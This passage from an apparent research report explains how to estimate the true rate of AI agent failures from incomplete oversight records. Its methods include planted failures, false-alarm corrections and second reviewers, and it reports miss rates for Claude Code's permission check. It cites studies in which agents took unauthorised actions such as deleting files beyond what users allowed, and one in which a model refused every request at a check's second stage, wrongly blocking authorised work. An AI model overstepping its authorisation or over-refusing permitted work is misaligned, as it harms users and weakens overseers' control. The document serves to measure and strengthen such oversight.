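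*A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) used this approach to estimate how often American companies misreport their accounts. Its data covered 25,889 firm-years from 6,641 profitable firms between 2004 and 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, had cited the firm for misconduct in about 0.5% of those firm-years.

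The data determine each firm's probability of a citation, which the researchers estimated with a flexible statistical method. They then divided this estimate by an assumed probability that the regulator discovers misconduct. The assumed probability averaged 30% and was about six times as high for the firm with the most press coverage as for a firm with none. The estimated share of firms engaged in misconduct did not exceed 15% in any version they tried.

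An average discovery rate isn't enough, because each case found in a poorly watched firm stands for many that were missed. Suppose the regulator discovers 55% of misconduct in half of the firms and 5% in the other half, and cites 0.5% of the firms in each half. The true rates are then 0.9% and 10%, or about 5.5% overall. Dividing 0.5% by the average discovery rate of 30% would give only 1.7%.

Assumptions about who gets caught can also reverse conclusions about who cheats. In one version of Hahn and colleagues' model, firms with higher income seemed more likely to misreport. When they assumed that high income attracts the regulator's attention, the relationship changed direction, and both versions fit the data.

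They also compared their method with a probit model from earlier research on securities fraud, using 2,000 simulated observations. The probit model was clearly more accurate when the simulated data matched its assumptions. When the true relationships were curved, its estimates were badly wrong, while theirs were not. The comparison favours their method, because they gave it the correct discovery probabilities each time. They acknowledge that their method could also have been "far off the mark" with the wrong probabilities.

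For the invented company under the lottery, the true failure rate is 0.8% divided by the catch rate for careful review. Suppose one analyst thinks this catch rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Ignoring sampling error, the analyst's median estimate of the true failure rate is 1.07%, with a 90% range of 0.82% to 1.52%. A colleague who narrows the catch rate to between 50% and 70% gets 1.33%, with a range of 1.16% to 1.57%. Both can explain exactly why they disagree, which is harder for two analysts who chose different curves. But they can't settle the disagreement from the log, because it rules out only catch rates below 0.8%.

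Simulation can combine many such assumptions and report a range instead of one figure. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) did this for deliberate tax fraud, a narrower category than all unpaid tax, and estimated annual losses of $116 billion to $304 billion. This range gives Congress a better idea of the uncertainty than a single number would.

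## How far would oversight have to shift to overturn a conclusion?

Many decisions about agents need only a comparison, such as whether failures are rarer than last month or whether one agent fails less often than another. Making a comparison requires less knowledge of the catch rate than estimating the true failure rate does, because we only need to know how much the catch rate differs between the two months or agents.

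Suppose every record is a real failure. Then r = θs in each of two periods, where s is the average catch rate, the share of all the period's failures that reached the log. Dividing one period's equation by the other's gives

θ₂/θ₁ = (r₂/r₁) × (s₁/s₂).

The true ratio of failure rates between two periods is the recorded ratio divided by the ratio of catch rates. If the catch rate halves from the first period to the second, the true ratio of second-period to first-period failures is twice the recorded one.

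The company doesn't know s₁/s₂, but it may be willing to assume that the two catch rates differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). The true ratio is then between the recorded ratio divided by Γ and the recorded ratio multiplied by Γ. So the company can infer the direction of a change from the log only if the recorded ratio is below 1/Γ or above Γ.

### A fall from 250 to 150

Suppose the invented company records 150 failures next month, down from 250, in the same number of sessions. The recorded ratio is 0.6. If Γ is 1.25, the true ratio is between 0.48 and 0.75, so failures fell by at least a quarter. If Γ is 2, the true ratio is between 0.3 and 1.2, so failures may have risen by as much as a fifth.

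The improvement disappears if the catch rate has fallen to 60% of its former level, a Γ of 1.67. This is the **tipping point**. In the first account of the company's log, the company caught 25% of 1,000 failures, so the tipping point is a current catch rate of 15%. In the second account, it caught 50% of 500 failures, so the tipping point is 30%. The relative drop is the same in both accounts, even though the first has twice as many failures.

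Because of sampling error, a smaller drop in the catch rate could overturn the conclusion. If failures and catches are independent, the 95% interval for the recorded ratio is about 0.49 to 0.73. A drop in the catch rate to 73% of its former level would therefore be enough to make the log consistent with no improvement.

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell much further than this within a session, from 17% to 5%, which is 29% of the starting level. But a monthly average includes both early and late catches. Suppose the company's reviewers tire in the same way, and 20% of failures in the first month came late in a session. The average catch rate for that month would be 14.6%. It would fall to 60% of that in the second month only if 69% of failures came late in a session. Fatigue alone could explain the fall only if sessions had become much longer, which the company can check.

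A drop in false alarms could also explain it. VanderWeele and Li (2018) study this problem for medical research in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*. They prove that if the true rate didn't change, a recorded ratio of 0.6 means the catch rate or the false-alarm rate must have fallen to 60% of its former level or lower. The recorded ratio is then a weighted average of the catch-rate and false-alarm-rate ratios, so they can't both be above 0.6.

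For example, 100 of the first month's 250 records may have been false alarms, and the company may then have started confirming failures before logging them. The log would fall to 150 even though the number of failures and the catch rate had not changed. Rechecking both months' records to the same standard would reveal this.

VanderWeele and Li think researchers dismiss measurement error too easily. Errors that are equally common in both groups often make a difference look smaller than it is, so researchers trust a difference that is still visible. That reasoning doesn't hold when the errors differ between the groups, as they do when oversight changes.

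### When only the mix of review changes

The average catch rate can fall even if reviewers at every level of effort are as good as before. Suppose the company halves both careful and light review:

| Oversight effort | Recorded failure rate | Sessions, first month | Records, first month | Sessions, second month | Records, second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 0.8% | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 40 |
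| Light review | 0.3% | 50,000 | 150 | 25,000 | 75 |
| No review | 0.05% | 40,000 | 20 | 70,000 | 35 |
| All sessions | | 100,000 | 250 | 100,000 | 150 |

In the first account of the log, where the failure rate is the same at every level of effort, the average catch rate falls from 25% to 15%. That is exactly the tipping point, and there were 1,000 failures in each month.

The company has to know why the mix of review changed, for instance from staffing records, before it can correct for the change. Applying the second month's recorded rates to the first month's mix gives 250 records again, so the improvement vanishes. That is correct if the company cut its reviewers' hours. But in the second account of the log, riskier work gets more review and every failure has a 50% chance of being logged. In that case, the second month's work was less risky and failures fell from 500 to 300, so the correction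 would hide a real improvement.

The mix of users can change quickly. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In an extreme case where users with such a rule catch nothing, the others catch as much as before, and the growth continues, the average catch rate would fall to 60% of its June level in about 20 weeks.

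A change in mix can also combine with a loss of attention. If the new mix alone would cut the average catch rate to 80% of its former level, and tired reviewers catch 75% as much as before at every level of effort, the rate falls to 80% × 75% = 60% of its former level. Together, the two changes reach the tipping point, though neither alone would overturn the company's conclusion.

Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, call the boundary formed by such combinations a **breakdown frontier**. They start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that would support it, whereas analysts usually start with the assumptions. This extends the "breakdown point" that Horowitz and Manski introduced in 1995 for a single assumption. For the company, the frontier is every pair of changes in mix and attention that multiply to 60%. It is more informative than two separate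 tipping points, each of which assumes that nothing else changed.

### Earlier uses of the idea

The symbol Γ comes from research on cause and effect without randomised experiments, where the statistician Paul Rosenbaum used it for the largest factor by which two people who look alike in the data could differ in their odds of receiving a treatment. *Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004) reports that it would take a very large hidden bias, Γ = 6, to explain away the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer in one well-known study. A bias of Γ = 1.3 could explain away the link between coffee and heart attacks in another.

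Rosenbaum's Γ limits a ratio of odds, whereas the company's version limits a ratio of probabilities. The two ratios are close when catch rates are low, but a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 80% doubles the probability and multiplies the odds by six. The company therefore can't use a value of Γ from a medical study without converting it.

Rosenbaum also shows that in large samples a study's design determines how much hidden bias it can withstand. Measuring several outcomes that a real effect should change together can improve the design. In one of his calculations, using three outcomes instead of one raised the critical Γ from 2.82 to 3.48. The company could separately count failures that come to light without review, such as outages. If those also fell by 40%, tired reviewers would be a poor explanation for the drop in recorded failures.

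**Tipping-point analysis** developed separately, for clinical trials in which some patients' outcomes are missing. *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays* (Liublinska and Rubin, 2012) credits Yan and colleagues with introducing it in 2009. The analyst lists every possible number of successes among the patients with missing outcomes in each group and marks the combinations that would change the trial's conclusion. In the paper's simulated example, 9 treated and 27 untreated patients had no recorded outcome, which leaves 280 combinations to check.

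Liublinska and Rubin object that the basic version doesn't show how likely each combination is. They add historical success rates to the display so that readers can see whether the tipping points are close to what earlier studies found. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, names tipping-point analysis in its 2021 guidance on clinical trials and recommends that researchers specify such analyses in advance. A company should likewise choose Γ before it sees whether failures went up or down.

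### Choosing Γ from evidence

Some researchers choose Γ by convention. *The Contribution of the Internet to Promoting Mental Health for Older Adults*, a survey study from China, describes Γ = 2 as a "generally used threshold value" for claiming that a study is free of hidden bias. But a tipping point measures how much bias would overturn a result, not how much bias there is. With a threshold of 2, every 40% fall in recorded failures would count as fragile and every 60% fall as secure, whether or not the company had just dismissed half its reviewers.

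Comparing the tipping point with measured differences makes more sense. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* (2026) does this for a simulated study in which some patients didn't return a health questionnaire. The estimated benefit of treatment would disappear if the treated patients who didn't respond were 7.2 points worse off than predicted. Measured differences between responders and non-responders corresponded to 4 to 6 points, so the paper describes 7.2 as borderline. The result would stop being statistically significant at 4.7 points, which is within the measured range.

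A company that has measured its catch rate repeatedly, perhaps by planting failures, can use past shifts in that rate to judge how large a shift is plausible. Economists do something similar when they compare how two groups change over time and assume that both would have changed in parallel without an intervention. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes how Rambachan and Roth limit the departure from parallel change after the intervention to a multiple, M, of the largest departure before it.

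Suppose the largest change in the invented company's catch rate between two months last year was a factor of 1.2. Allowing a change of the same size means Γ = 1.2, and allowing one twice as large means Γ = 1.2² = 1.44, because the changes are ratios. The improvement would still hold for any change up to about 2.8 times the largest one last year, or 1.7 times after allowing for sampling error in the two counts, which is fairly reassuring. By contrast, *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), a study of physicians' productivity, reports a breakdown value of about 0.06, meaning that a departure only 6% as large as the biggest earlier one would overturn its main result.

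A steady history can also be misleading. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that past departures may be small even when the current one is large, and that limits based on the past will then exclude the true value. A year of stable catch rates with the same reviewers and tools is weak evidence about the catch rate in the month when the company replaces manual approval with an automated check.

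For a month like that, the company should look at what happened when oversight changed elsewhere. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects that participants repaired rose by a factor of 1.8 after they saw their first results. The share of harm that American hospitals captured rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6 between the inspectors' two reviews, partly because the later review counted more kinds of surveillance. All of these factors exceed 1.67, so a 40% fall in recorded failures is decent evidence of improvement if review stays the same, but weak evidence after a reorganisation.

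### Comparing two agents

The same formula applies if the 250 and 150 records come from two agents, A and B, with 100,000 sessions each. Even if the same mix of reviewers checks both, the catch rates can differ because the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose half of agent A's failures are as easy to catch as the easiest defect in *Looks Fine to Me* (caught 75% of the time) and half are as hard to catch as the hardest (8%). Reviewers would then catch 41.5% of A's failures. If only a quarter of agent B's failures are easy to catch and the rest are hard, reviewers would catch about 25% of them, which is about 60% of A's rate. B would then have about 40% fewer recorded failures than A even if the two agents failed equally often.

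This matters most when the company upgrades to a more capable agent. If the new agent has stopped making obvious mistakes but still makes subtle ones, the recorded ratio will exaggerate the improvement. Γ should therefore usually be larger when comparing two agents than when comparing two ordinary months of the same agent.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison between manual mode, in which users approve the agent's actions, and auto mode, which relies on the automated check. It covers the model-graded sessions mentioned earlier, which Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged for review in May and June 2026. The sessions come only from accounts that allow Anthropic to analyse their data.

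Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in manual mode and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The manual rate was about 2.6 times the auto rate, and it was higher at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions only. For all sessions in a mode, the share with serious unrequested harm is

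h = Fp + (1 − F)u,

where F is the share of sessions that the pipeline flags, p is the share of flagged sessions with such harm, and u is the share of unflagged sessions with such harm. Anthropic published p for each mode, but not F or u.

Suppose first that unflagged sessions contain no serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes, there are 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 24 in auto mode. But if it flags 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto sessions, there are about 63 in each. Auto mode therefore has the lower rate of harm only if its flagging rate is less than about 2.6 times the rate in manual mode.

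Now suppose the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes but misses some harm. Counting only flagged sessions, auto mode has 39 fewer harmful sessions per 100,000. That advantage disappears if unflagged auto sessions include about 1 more seriously harmful session per 2,500 than unflagged manual sessions do. If the pipeline flags only 0.1% of sessions, about 1 more per 26,000 is enough.

Flagging rates could plausibly differ in either direction. Auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption, and a longer session gives the pipeline more chances to flag something harmless. That would lower the share of flagged sessions that involve real harm without making the agent safer. But the automated check may also stop dangerous actions before they trigger a flag. Auto mode would then have fewer flagged sessions, and its true advantage would be larger than 2.6.

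Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic gives no session counts, but if each mode had 1,000 flagged sessions, sampling error alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.2.

Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence that auto mode prevents harm, because it compared people and the automated check on the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The test makes the direction of the flagged-session result believable, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary sessions in either mode.

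### Records that begin with a police stop

Researchers who study racial bias in policing have a similar problem, because police records usually include only people officers decided to stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examined about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013.

Suppose officers stop white people only for serious crimes, but stop people from minorities for minor reasons too. The stopped white people will then be more dangerous on average, and officers may use force against a larger share of them. An analyst who sees only the records of these stops might conclude that officers are biased against white people.

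Knox and colleagues calculate how the answer depends on ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that officers wouldn't have made if the person had been white. The records contain almost no information about ρ, so they took values from other research. One study's results implied that ρ was 32% for black civilians. In another, stops produced evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white suspects but 2.5% of black suspects. If justified stops succeed equally often for both groups, at least 34% of the stops of black suspects were extra stops that officers wouldn't have made if the suspect had been white. The share would be higher if the extra stops sometimes produced evidence.

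An analysis that assumed no bias in stops would attribute 10% of the recorded uses of force against black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination. Correcting for bias in stops, with the conservative value of ρ, raised the figure to 39%. The corrected estimate still depends on other assumptions, including that officers report all uses of force and that, after adjustment for the recorded circumstances, they encounter white and minority civilians in similar situations.

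The 2.5% and 3.8% are the same kind of rate as Anthropic's 2.4% and 6.3%. In the police data, Knox and colleagues interpret the lower success rate as a sign that officers stopped black people on weaker grounds. By the same arithmetic, if 62% of flagged auto-mode sessions were extra flags on harmless work, that would explain the whole difference between the modes.

Knox and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, two more numbers would be enough to calculate the overall effect of race on the use of force: how many white and how many minority civilians the police encountered, including those they didn't stop. They suggest using traffic cameras to count passing drivers. These totals are enough because officers use no force on people they don't stop. But an unflagged agent session can still contain harm, so Anthropic would need a graded random sample of the unflagged sessions as well as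 the number of sessions and flags in each mode.

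## What do planted failures tell us about real ones?

A **planted failure** is a known failure that a company slips into the work its reviewers check to see whether they catch it. The company knows how many failures it planted, so it can calculate the share its reviewers caught. It can't do this for real failures because it doesn't know how many there were.

Suppose the invented company plants 200 failures among the sessions that get careful review, and its reviewers catch 150 of them, or 75%. If they catch real failures equally often, the 80 real failures on record are three-quarters of the total. The 10,000 sessions then contained about 107 real failures (80 / 0.75), so the true rate is 1.07% rather than the recorded 0.8%. This estimate applies to the whole month if the company assigns review by lottery, and otherwise only to the carefully reviewed sessions.

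Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between about 0.8% and 1.3%. Planting thousands more failures would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 80 records of real failures.

The test also gives the company a measured lower bound on the catch rate, which is 70% after a cautious allowance for chance. Using this bound instead of the assumed 50% reduces the maximum number of failures implied by the 80 records from 160 to 114.

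### Correcting for false alarms

Dividing by the catch rate works only if every record is a real failure. If reviewers also flag some failure-free sessions, we have to solve the full equation, w = θs + (1 − θ)f, for the true failure rate:

θ = (w − f) / (s − f),

where w is the share of sessions flagged, s is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this the **Rogan-Gladen correction**, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. If the company's careful reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of failure-free sessions, the estimate falls from 1.07% to 0.93%. If they wrongly flag 0.4%, it falls to 0.54%, and at 0.8% it reaches zero. Planted failures measure only s, so the company also has to measure f, or recheck its records and drop the false alarms.

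The correction becomes useless when s and f are close together. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in three coding agents. On operations tasks with vague instructions, Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but also 19 of the 52 authorised ones. So s was 46%, f was 37%, and the denominator, s − f, was about 9 percentage points. A one-point error in the flag rate would move the estimated failure rate by about 11 points.

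A high catch rate can be misleading by itself. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused all 197 requests that reached the check's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

### When real failures are harder to catch

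The estimate of 1.07% assumes that reviewers catch real failures as often as planted ones. If they catch real failures only half as often, they catch 37.5% of them, and the true rate is 0.8% / 0.375 = 2.13%, or about 213 failures. The planting test would give the same result in both cases.

The company can at least calculate how much harder real failures can be to catch than planted ones before its original floor of 50% fails. The floor holds if the company catches real failures at least about 70% as often as planted ones, since 70% of its cautious 70% estimate for planted failures is roughly 50%.

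Planted failures are often too conspicuous because their designers want no dispute about whether they are failures. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even though the commands were clearly dangerous. A low catch rate on conspicuous failures is strong evidence of poor oversight, but a high one is much weaker evidence of good oversight. Reviewers who expect tests may also learn to recognise planted failures by irrelevant details, such as made-up file names.

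The mix of failures matters too. Suppose half of the 200 planted failures were unwanted deletions, of which reviewers caught 95, and half were errors in calculations, of which they caught 55. If the 80 real records consist of 38 deletions and 42 calculation errors, the company should correct each type separately:

| Type of failure | Recorded | Catch rate when planted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
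| Deletions | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| Calculation errors | 42 | 55% | 76 |
| Both | 80 | 75% | 116 |

Adjusting for the type of failure raises the estimate from 107 to 116, because calculation errors make up about two-thirds of the real failures but only half of the planted ones. The company can't make this adjustment for a type of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Planting in unreviewed work

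The upper bound for the whole month depends mostly on unreviewed sessions, where the company assumed that at least 2% of failures are found. Suppose it plants 200 failures there and staff eventually report 10. A cautious lower bound on the share of failures found is then about 2.7%, which reduces the upper bound on failures in those sessions from 1,000 to about 740. Planting 200 failures in carefully reviewed sessions reduced the upper bound by only 46.

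Unreviewed failures usually come to light because they cause damage, but planted failures have to be harmless. A company could back up a file, remove it and see whether anyone complains, but it can't corrupt its billing records to find out how long people take to notice. This makes the catch rate for unreviewed failures, which the company most needs to know, the hardest to measure with planted ones.

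### People miss more when failures are rare

Planting failures also makes failures more common, which can change how well people find them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of trials. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the **low-prevalence effect**.

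A test session in which half of the work contains failures could therefore overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. With Wolfe's figures, the test would give a catch rate of 93% when the ordinary rate was 70%, so the company would estimate a true failure rate of 0.86% instead of 1.14%.

The effect also occurs among experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session.

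*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold rose, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a target, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items showed no consistent change. Planting many failures may therefore lower reviewers' thresholds, so that they catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

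The effect may be smaller for people who review agents than it was in many experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get that feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. But an agent's failures may be much rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which appeared in 2% to 5% of trials.

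### Does planting change what it measures?

If planting failures makes reviewers more alert, they may also catch more real failures during the planting period. The measured catch rate would then be right for that period but too high for periods without planting.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. Students then found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.7%. If planting had the same proportional effect on the company's reviewers, their catch rate in months without planted failures would be about 69% instead of 75%, and a recorded failure rate of 0.8% would mean a true rate of 1.16%.

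When students searched for both T and O but researchers planted only one of them, the students got better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often. A company that plants only deletions may therefore train its reviewers to find deletions, and the catch rate it measures would overstate how often they catch other failures, even in the same month.

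*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people miss rare targets because they disengage when targets seldom appear. If planting worked mainly by keeping people engaged, though, it should have helped them find both letters. Real failures are far more varied than Ts and Os, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting several kinds of weapon, for example, would help people find weapons in general.

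Airports already do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake images of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners who do badly over a month have to take extra training, so they have a strong reason to look for the fake images. According to Becker and colleagues, performance data from the system are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to study how well it works.

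The company can limit these problems by planting a few varied failures every month. Its careful reviewers see about 107 real failures a month, so planting 200 in one month would nearly triple the share of sessions with a failure. Planting 20 a month for ten months would raise that share only from about 1.1% to 1.3%, and the effect on reviewers' alertness would be small and the same each month.

### Reusing a catch rate on new work

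Companies will be tempted to measure a catch rate once and apply it to later agents. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error this causes. Let s₀ and f₀ be the catch rate and false-alarm rate in the original test, and s₁ and f₁ the actual rates on the new work. In large samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is wrong by

B = [θ(s₁ − s₀) + (1 − θ)(f₁ − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀).

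To get this, substitute the actual flag rate, θs₁ + (1 − θ)f₁, into the correction with the old rates, then subtract θ.

Suppose the company measured its 75% catch rate on short sessions, but a new agent works in long sessions, and reviewers catch only 50% of failures in those. If 1.6% of the new sessions contain a failure, reviewers record failures in 0.8% of them, and the company again estimates 1.07%. The formula gives the same error: 1.6% × (50% − 75%) / 75% = −0.53 percentage points.

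When failures are rare, the false-alarm term can matter just as much, because it applies to nearly all sessions. If false alarms rose from zero to 0.2% of failure-free sessions, the estimate would increase by about 0.26 percentage points.

Accuracy can vary a lot with session length. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AI judges that graded whether web agents had completed their tasks. One judge recognised 84% of successes in the shortest third of sessions but only 18% in the longest third. For two other judges, the share fell from about 88% to 36% and 48%. A company that used the first judge to look for failures would therefore get false alarms on 16% of successful short sessions and 82% of successful long ones. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it doesn't show length alone caused the drop.

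Errors of this kind can also put agents in the wrong order. A worse agent appears better when the errors favour it by more than the true gap between the two agents. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, using one pair of error rates for all of them never produced the correct ranking in 250 attempts.

Measuring error rates separately for each kind of work would solve the problem, but it takes a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated sessions into 48 categories by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labelled sessions, only 21% of the new work fell into categories that had at least five successes and five failures. With 4,800, the share rose to 80%. For work in the remaining categories, the analyst can't usefully bound the failure rate without adding an assumption.

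### Testing on failures that somebody noticed

Testing on real failures avoids artificial examples but introduces a different bias. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's automated check missed 17% of the 52 real examples of overstepping mentioned earlier. With so few examples, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

Somebody had noticed all 52, so actions that people find hard to spot are underrepresented. If the check also tends to miss those actions, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this problem for medical tests in 1983, and it is now called **verification bias**. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients who already look ill, so a study that includes only examined patients can make a test seem better at detecting disease than it is.

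Suppose agents take 1,000 dangerous actions, half of them obvious and half subtle:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Noticed by people | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Check's miss rate | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Misses among noticed actions | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The check misses 35% of all dangerous actions, but only 60 of the 350 that people noticed, or 17%.

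Anthropic's later study with planted commands shows the same bias in real data. The check missed 11% of the planted commands, but only 6 of the 143 that testers had denied, or 4% (calculated from the published counts). Testing the check only on denied commands would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half.

Anthropic also used the 52 actions while designing the check, for instance to adjust its first stage and to decide what information it should receive. That could make the 17% too low as well, because designers tend to choose whatever works on their own examples. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history.

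### Testing on ambiguous instructions

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete old files or code branches, often leaving the exact targets unclear. Agents attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 (81%) went ahead.

In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which Claude Code allows without running the check. Of the 91 unsafe actions that the check did evaluate, it missed 64, or 70%. The overall miss rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Tasks that involved deleting old files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the rate would have been 64%.

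Yang and colleagues used the same requests with newer versions of the agent and the check. The check missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%). When they resubmitted the same 24 actions, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

Yang and colleagues also questioned what these misses mean, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products they tested broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked for old files to be deleted without saying whose, but under the answer key, only the user's own could be deleted. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, Claude Code's check missed 8% of that product's share of these actions, down from 67%. Agents that restarted the tasks with the rules attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Clear instructions therefore reduced the failure rate as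 well as raising the catch rate.

Published miss rates for Claude Code's protections now range from about 6% to 81%:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Planted commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that people noticed (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
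| Ambiguous requests, including file edits (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

Some of the variation comes from changes to the software, but most of the tests also used very different failures. Anthropic also reports a 7% miss rate for attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into recorded coding sessions, but warns against treating it as the rate on real traffic.

The 17% miss rate comes from failures that people noticed, and the 81% rate comes from requests that researchers made ambiguous on purpose, so neither is the rate on all traffic. Ji and colleagues say the two aren't directly comparable. Neither study measured what share of dangerous actions in ordinary use resembles the ambiguous ones. If 10% did and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, it would be 49%.

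The choice greatly affects the corrected failure count. If the check blocked 100 real failures, the total would be about 120 at a miss rate of 17% and about 526 at a miss rate of 81%.

### Reporting a minimum beside the estimate

A corrected estimate depends heavily on the catch rate, so it helps to publish a minimum that doesn't depend on it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on reassigning support tickets. An agent that produced the secret code at the end must have broken the rule, and a simple program could check for the code.

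The program found violations in 227 of 1,440 runs, so the violation rate was at least 15.8%. An AI judge then read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331. If all of those were real violations, the rate would be 38.8%.

To correct for the judge's errors, an expert examined 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. The expert confirmed violations in 36 of the flagged runs and found none in the other 64 runs. Caldwell and colleagues therefore used a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the combined counts gives an overall violation rate of about 32%.

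The catch rate of 100% is uncertain. A sample of 50 of the 882 runs that the judge left unflagged contained no violations, but up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still contain one. At 6%, the judge would have missed about 50 violations, and its catch rate would be near 82%.

*ScopeBench* also shows that reusing old error rates can lead an analyst to dismiss real violations. On an earlier set of 100 runs, the judge had raised false alarms on 35% of the runs without violations. It flagged only 27% of the 1,213 new runs, so a correction with the old rate would have attributed every flag to error and left only the 227 proven violations. Yet in 46 of the flagged runs, the agent had found the secret code and not submitted it, which proves that those violations were real.

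## What does a second reviewer add?

Reviewers may catch planted failures more or less often than real ones. A second reviewer avoids this problem, because the real failures that one reviewer finds can be used to test the other.

Suppose a second team goes through the invented company's 10,000 carefully reviewed sessions without seeing the first team's records. The first team found 80 failures. The second finds 60, and 48 of them are also on the first list. The first team caught 48 of the second team's 60 failures, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were 80 / 0.8 = 100 failures in total. The two lists together contain 92 different failures, so both teams would have missed 8.

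In general, suppose there are N failures and the two reviewers catch shares s₁ and s₂ of them. The first list then has n₁ = Ns₁ failures and the second has n₂ = Ns₂. If the reviewers catch failures independently, the overlap is m = Ns₁s₂. Multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the overlap cancels both catch rates:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Missed by both = (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

Ecologists call this the **Lincoln-Petersen estimate**, and the general method **capture-recapture**. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. George Pólya applied the same reasoning to two proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*.

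*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* used the method to count infections recorded in two databases. The paper lists four assumptions: both sources cover the same population, the analyst can match their records, neither source relies on the other, and every case has the same chance of entering a given source. The small-sample version of the formula used in the study still gives an estimate of about 100 failures for the company, with a 95% interval of about 92 to 108.

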